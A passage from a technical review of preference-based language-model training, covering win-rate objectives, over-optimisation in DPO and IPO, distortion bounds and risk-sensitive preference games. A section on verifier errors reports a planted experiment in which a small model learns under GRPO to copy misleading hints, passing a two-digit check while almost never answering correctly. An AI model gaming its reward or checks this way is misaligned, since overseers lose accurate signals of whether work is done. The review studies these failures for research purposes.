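| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

Opponents that were mostly the current policy, with a little of the reference mixed in, gave the best results. The exact best value of w is uncertain. Sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points, but results jump by more than that between neighbouring values of w, so chance differences between training runs probably matter too. It is much clearer that the fixed opponent gave worse results.

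The policy trained to beat a fixed opponent, the reference policy, had the lowest win rate against it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests "preference hacking", meaning that the policy exploited mistakes in the preference model, but the paper's figures point to a different cause. Measured by the training preference model with the KL penalty included, the fixed-opponent policy scored 0.933 against the reference and the self-play policy scored 0.981, even though only the fixed-opponent policy was trained to maximise this score. A policy that exploits its preference model should do well on its own objective, and this one did poorly, so training had not got close to the optimum. One possible reason is that a policy soon wins nearly every comparison with a weak opponent, which leaves it little to learn from.

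In theory, self-play is more exposed to errors in the preference model than a fixed opponent is, at least at the optimum. These results don't contradict that, because the policies may have been far from any optimum. At a KL weight of 0.008, the limit on the density ratio in self-play is exp(125), and no policy would get near it in 10,000 steps. The comparison with ordinary RLHF is loose because RLHF used a separate reward model and a KL weight of 0.05. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" presents the experiment as a demonstration and does not claim that its approach is superior.

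### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and IPO have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using seven KL weights for each method. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and a formula of the kind that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reward models fitted the curve well:

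win rate ≈ d (a − b log d), where d = √KL and a and b are fitted constants

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With small KL weights, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

IPO, whose objective is a bounded win probability, was less prone to over-optimisation. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none, but the smallest model over-optimised almost immediately under every method. IPO also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same KL weight, which may partly explain why it over-optimised less.

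The losses may explain why IPO stays closer. IPO's loss pulls the policy back when it overshoots its target, and DPO's loss never does this. SLiC, the third method in the study, has a loss that stops falling at a target but doesn't rise again, and it performed much like DPO. IPO's pull may therefore matter more in training than the ceiling on win probability from which Azar and colleagues derived the loss.

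Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relation between how well a policy's density ratios predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons and how often its summaries won. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation, so the policies must have been exploiting more than the annotators' preference for long answers.

Later work confirms that the problem is not limited to these small models. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the rise and fall as common to methods of this type. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several of them on summaries and conversations at a KL weight of 0.01. All the earlier methods over-optimised except χPO, which adds a chi-squared divergence to the penalty. The paper's own method, which reweights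 the recorded responses to reflect how likely the current policy is to produce them, also avoided the decline and ended much closer to the reference policy. Both methods succeeded by limiting how far the policy moves, and neither depends on a bounded win probability.

### A pass/fail reward that training still gamed

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies rewards from a verifier, an automatic checker that returns 1 if it accepts a response and 0 if it doesn't. Neither the reward nor its error can exceed 1, so neither can be heavy-tailed.

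In the language-model experiment, each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others. A correct answer has all twelve output digits right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a misleading hint, which ends in the correct two digits but has at least one error before them. A model that copies the hint passes the check with a wrong answer.

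The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, and repeated this with five random seeds and two mixtures.

| Share of failing answers in the mixture | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
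| 40% | 69.5% | 99.4% | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 80.5% | 98.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% |

After only 320 training responses per run, the model passed the verifier almost every time but was almost useless at the task. Replacing the pass/fail reward with a win rate within each group would have changed nothing. Correct answers and copied hints would still tie, and each response in a group would still get one of only two possible rewards, so GRPO's standardised rewards would be the same.

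A KL penalty might have helped here, because it tends to keep equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as in the reference policy. In the 40% mixture, correct answers made up about 44% of the accepted responses at the start. If that share were the same for every prompt, the optimal policy at a very small KL weight would be correct about 44% of the time, which is better than 30.5%. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes the check is equally good under the objective, and the training process determines which one the model reaches.

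Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which gamed responses take over. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probabilities of correct, gamed and rejected responses, and let q be the gamed share of accepted responses. For small, exact training steps without a KL penalty, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so gaming can reinforce itself. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour gamed responses even more. That seems plausible here because copying a hint is a single behaviour that works on every prompt, whereas a correct answer requires six separate replacements.

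Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to the training data can detect the problem, because the verifier gives correct and gamed responses the same reward. To fix this, they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, for correctness and trained the model against the errors they found. The model then reached 95.2% correctness.

This experiment deliberately made gaming easy by planting a hint and using a model that had already learned to copy it. The result therefore doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice, but it shows that a reward with a maximum of 1 can fail as completely as Fu and colleagues' raw score did.

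### The missing experiment

A win rate could help because it removes heavy tails, because its ceiling weakens the incentive to keep optimising, or because it comes from a more accurate model of preferences. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. PAR changed the bound without varying the tail. Pref-GRPO's pairwise model changed both the objective and the source of the preferences. The power-transformation experiments made the tail heavier but didn't train on win rates.

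An experiment could separate the effect of tail weight from other causes by stretching only a reward model's highest scores, which makes the tail heavier but preserves the ranking of all scores and the spacing of ordinary ones. Researchers would then train policies on the raw scores, on sigmoid win probabilities and on hard win rates, without a critic and without dividing by the standard deviation. They would use human judgements to compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Stretching can't affect hard win rates, so if the raw score's disadvantage grew as the tail became heavier, tail weight would be the cause. If hard win rates were already better before any stretching, the cause would have to be something else, such as the bound.

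The same design could measure the effect of preference errors. The researchers would plant a recognisable kind of useless response and vary only its rank, placing it above the good responses in some runs and below them in others. If the policy learned to produce the useless response in every run that ranked it first, even with hard win rates and no stretching, then the ranking error alone could cause the failure.

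## What is lost when the size of a benefit or harm no longer counts?

A win probability depends on how often a response is better, not on how much better it is. Suppose a new policy and its rival face the same 100 cases. The new policy's response is better by 1 unit of true utility in 95 of them and worse by 1,000 units in the other five. It wins 95% of comparisons, but its mean utility relative to its rival is

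(95 × 1 − 5 × 1,000) / 100 = −49.05

If the new policy were worse by 19 units in each comparison it lost, the two policies would be equally useful. Its win rate would still be 95% if it were worse by a million units in each of those comparisons, so it would beat the other policy in a preference game without a KL penalty, even if the preference model were correct about every comparison.

### When size matters

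The size of a benefit or harm matters when one choice has to serve many cases. The same answer may help most users and endanger a few, or a model may be unable to tell a dangerous prompt from a harmless one. If training could choose a response for each case separately, it could keep the new response in 95 cases and the rival's in five, and knowing which response is better would be enough. Training also makes trade-offs between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of them ended with a higher loss than they started with.

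The KL penalty creates a trade-off even within one prompt. In the earlier example of two equally common responses, one of which always beats the other, the fixed-opponent objective at β = 0.1 gives the worse response a probability of 0.67%, whether its fault is a spelling mistake or a fatal drug dose. The expected loss is 0.0067 if the fault does 1 unit of harm and 6.7 if it does 1,000. A policy trained on an accurate score with the same KL weight would almost never give the fatal response, because a gap of 1,000 multiplies that response's odds by e^(−10,000).

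### When true outcomes are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues recommend light-tailed or bounded rewards to avoid catastrophic Goodhart, but they also describe a case where this advice backfires. A stock-trading agent should earn reward for profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If developers clip the reward to a bounded range, the agent has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range. Over 100 days, a strategy that earns 1 unit on 95 days and loses 1,000 on the other five has a mean daily return of −49.05. Clipping each day's reward to between −1 and 1 raises the mean reward to +0.90, so the agent is rewarded for a strategy that loses money.

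Clipping can also be harmless. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. They suggest this can work when the original reward wasn't the real goal.

An unbounded score can give too much weight to extreme errors. Bounding it limits the influence of a large error X, but also that of a large true utility V, because training uses only their sum, U = V + X. Extreme true outcomes can then get too little weight. If the response scoring 10,000 in the three-response example really were worth 10,000, mean utility at β = 0.05 would be about 28 under the fixed-opponent objective and about 7,800 in self-play. Maximising the raw score would give nearly 10,000, even at a KL weight of 100.

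A developer could also cap only the high scores. This would remove the heavy upper tail that the mechanism of Theorem 1 needs, while large negative scores would still count in full. With rewards capped at 1, the trading strategy above would keep its mean of −49.05. The log of a sigmoid has roughly this shape, since it never exceeds 0 but falls without limit. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, it prevented the collapse seen with raw scores, but the resulting policy had a much lower win rate than the one trained with their bounded reward. We can't tell from those win rates whether the policy avoided more of the severe errors. A one-sided cap helps only if the score reflects how bad the worst responses are.

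### Do reward-model scores measure stakes?

The gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that people choose one over the other, and Whitfill and Slocum argue that these scores can badly misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. If 99% of people choose the better response in each case, the gap is 4.6 in both.

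In the 100 cases, ordinary RLHF can therefore make the same mistake as a win rate. If annotators choose the better response 99% of the time in every case, the new policy's average score is higher than its rival's by 0.95 × 4.6 − 0.05 × 4.6, or about 4.1. The rival would score higher only if the score gap in the five disastrous cases were more than 19 times the gap in the other 95. Even if annotators chose the small improvements only 60% of the time, they would have to reject the disasters with odds above 2,200 to 1. Real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of responses, which is too few to measure such odds directly.

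Preference comparisons provide almost no information about the size of very large gaps, so an enormous lead in a reward model's scores mostly reflects how the network extrapolates. Replacing that lead with a win probability may therefore discard little information about how much is actually at stake.

Moderate gaps can carry more information. If people choose one improvement 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gaps are 0.41 and 2.2. A sigmoid win probability preserves much of this difference, since the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4 above an even chance. A hard win rate loses it because each improvement counts as one win.

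Whether these frequencies measure utility depends on how people make mistakes. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) distinguishes purely ordinal comparisons, which contain no information about the size of a difference in utility, from choices whose randomness depends on that size, which can reveal it over repeated observations. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that developers mostly can't verify such a noise model and would also need to know its exact form. Zhao and colleagues prove that training can still end far from the best policy if the odds of choosing a response follow the ratio of the two utilities instead of the exponential of their difference.

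### How far can winning fall short of average utility?

Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on how much average utility the preference game can lose when users disagree. The result covers one prompt at a time and assumes utilities between 0 and 1, unlimited comparisons, and the same sensitivity s of choices to utilities for every user. It bounds the game's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. The bound rises from 1.08 at s = 1 to 5.0 at s = 10 and 50 at s = 100, because choices become more consistent as s grows, and the noise in people's choices is the only evidence of how much they care.

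When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a better ratio. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a small minority has a strong preference. At s = 5, suppose 2.5% of users get utility 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the other 97.5% get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The sigmoid flattens out for large gaps, so the minority's preference raises A's win rate by less than its size would warrant. Each response then wins half its comparisons against every other, so no method can identify A from the data, even though A's average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the others' 0.0098 and close to the game's bound.

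Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee, even though its scores have no ceiling. When s is large and there is no KL limit, its worst-case distortion is at least about s, twice the game's. Under a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially, but this requires comparison data whose mix of responses is very different from the reference policy's. When annotators compare the reference policy's own responses, the only known lower bound is about s.

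A low distortion doesn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose the 100 cases are 100 users who receive the same recipe, and five are dangerously allergic to one ingredient. To fit the assumptions, we rescale utility so that −1,000 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 1. The recipe's average utility is then 0.95, and the safe alternative's is 0.999. Their ratio is only 1.05, although the recipe is worse by an average of 49.05 original units per user. If a gap of one original unit makes people choose the better response 73% of the time, the sensitivity s is 1,001 and the recipe wins 69% of comparisons. At that sensitivity, the bound allows a ratio of about 500.

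Information about users can remove the trade-off. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy whose answers can depend on a user's groups. The policy achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, even if groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. A system given information about the allergies could then learn the right answer from comparisons alone. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary preference game. However, developers must specify the groups in advance, and coffee ratings involve no extreme harms.

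The size of a benefit or harm can matter even when everyone agrees. Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as choosing among strategies it learned before RLHF, though it cannot always identify which strategy a prompt needs. They prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. A cautious strategy is especially likely to be undervalued, because it often loses by a little and occasionally prevents a large failure.

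Their example is a model that backtracks to check its own reasoning. On 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of an annotator, usually preferred the direct answer. This shows how comparisons can penalize caution when nothing goes wrong, though it doesn't measure the value of backtracking on questions where the direct answer would have been wrong.

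### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz and colleagues try to restore attention to bad outcomes within the preference game. In the equilibrium condition, a risk measure R takes the place of the average win probability:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(R[P(y beats y')]/β), with y' drawn from π*

One risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average win probability over the worst fraction α of match-ups. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of winning against everything the opponent produces. Another has a 90% chance against three quarters of the opponent's responses and a 10% chance against the rest. The second has the higher average, 70%, but at α = 0.25 its CVaR is only 10%, while the first's is 60%. Entropic risk, the other main option, also emphasizes low win probabilities, but its weights change smoothly instead of at a cutoff.

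They prove that the new game has a symmetric equilibrium, so developers can still train a single policy against itself. Their guarantee of fast convergence holds only when the distortion from the risk measure is below half the KL weight. Stronger optimisation uses a smaller KL weight, so the guarantee then allows less risk aversion. Beyond that limit, training may cycle. They also show that the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons. For entropic risk, though, the bound includes a factor of e^(4λ), where λ is the degree of risk aversion. At λ = 10, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

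The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human preferences and separate labels for the severity of harm. A response counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives average win rates on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Ordinary game | Entropic risk, τ = 10 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 37.1% ± 9.5 | 36.8% ± 9.1 |
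| Safety conflicts with preference | 33.8% ± 9.7 | 40.3% ± 8.9 | 37.2% ± 8.9 |
| Most severe harms | 57.2% ± 5.7 | 60.9% ± 4.8 | 56.5% ± 5.6 |
| Mild harms | 50.8% ± 7.0 | 53.6% ± 7.1 | 49.4% ± 8.1 |

These figures support a more cautious reading than that of Horwitz and colleagues, who consider the benefit unambiguous. Each average is based on about a dozen prompts, and the ranges overlap. On the most severe harms, only one of the five risk-sensitive versions compared beat the ordinary game.

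A risk measure of this kind cannot recover magnitudes that the comparisons never recorded. In the 100 cases, the new policy wins 95 and loses five against its rival. Any measure that prefers more wins to fewer must favour the new policy, and the measure's value is the same whether a loss does 1 unit of harm or 1,000. The method can detect a response that is very likely to lose to particular opponents, but not how severe those losses are. Versions that give extra weight to severe harms during training get the severity information from separate labels in the dataset.

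### Asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the missing information has to come from outside the comparisons. Suppose each of two models gives the better response on one of two prompts. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm that uses only that data would pick the same model for both developers, and one of them would get the model that is worse by their own priorities.

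One remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and to fit the difference between the two responses' scores to that amount. Annotators made about 25,000 such judgements and reported taking only 6–10% longer than for a plain comparison. In one experiment, they also said which of two models that differed on just three prompts they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on plain comparisons.

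The gain was smaller in full training on real judgements. The method that used payments favoured the better response 51.6% of the time, about as often as DPO, which doesn't use them (51.1%). When each comparison was weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on purely stylistic differences, as we would expect if using payments shifts training effort towards what matters more.

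The payments are hypothetical, and their distribution has thin tails. Extreme stakes may be rare in ordinary chat data, or people may be unable to express them on such a scale. Either way, we can't tell from these data whether payments would reflect a harm 1,000 times as large as a typical improvement. Unbounded payments would also bring back the risk of catastrophic Goodhart, because a model that predicts them can make enormous errors.

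Developers may not need a numerical judgement for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that keeps distortion below a constant while the number of such judgements grows only as the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could provide these judgements by flagging especially poor responses.
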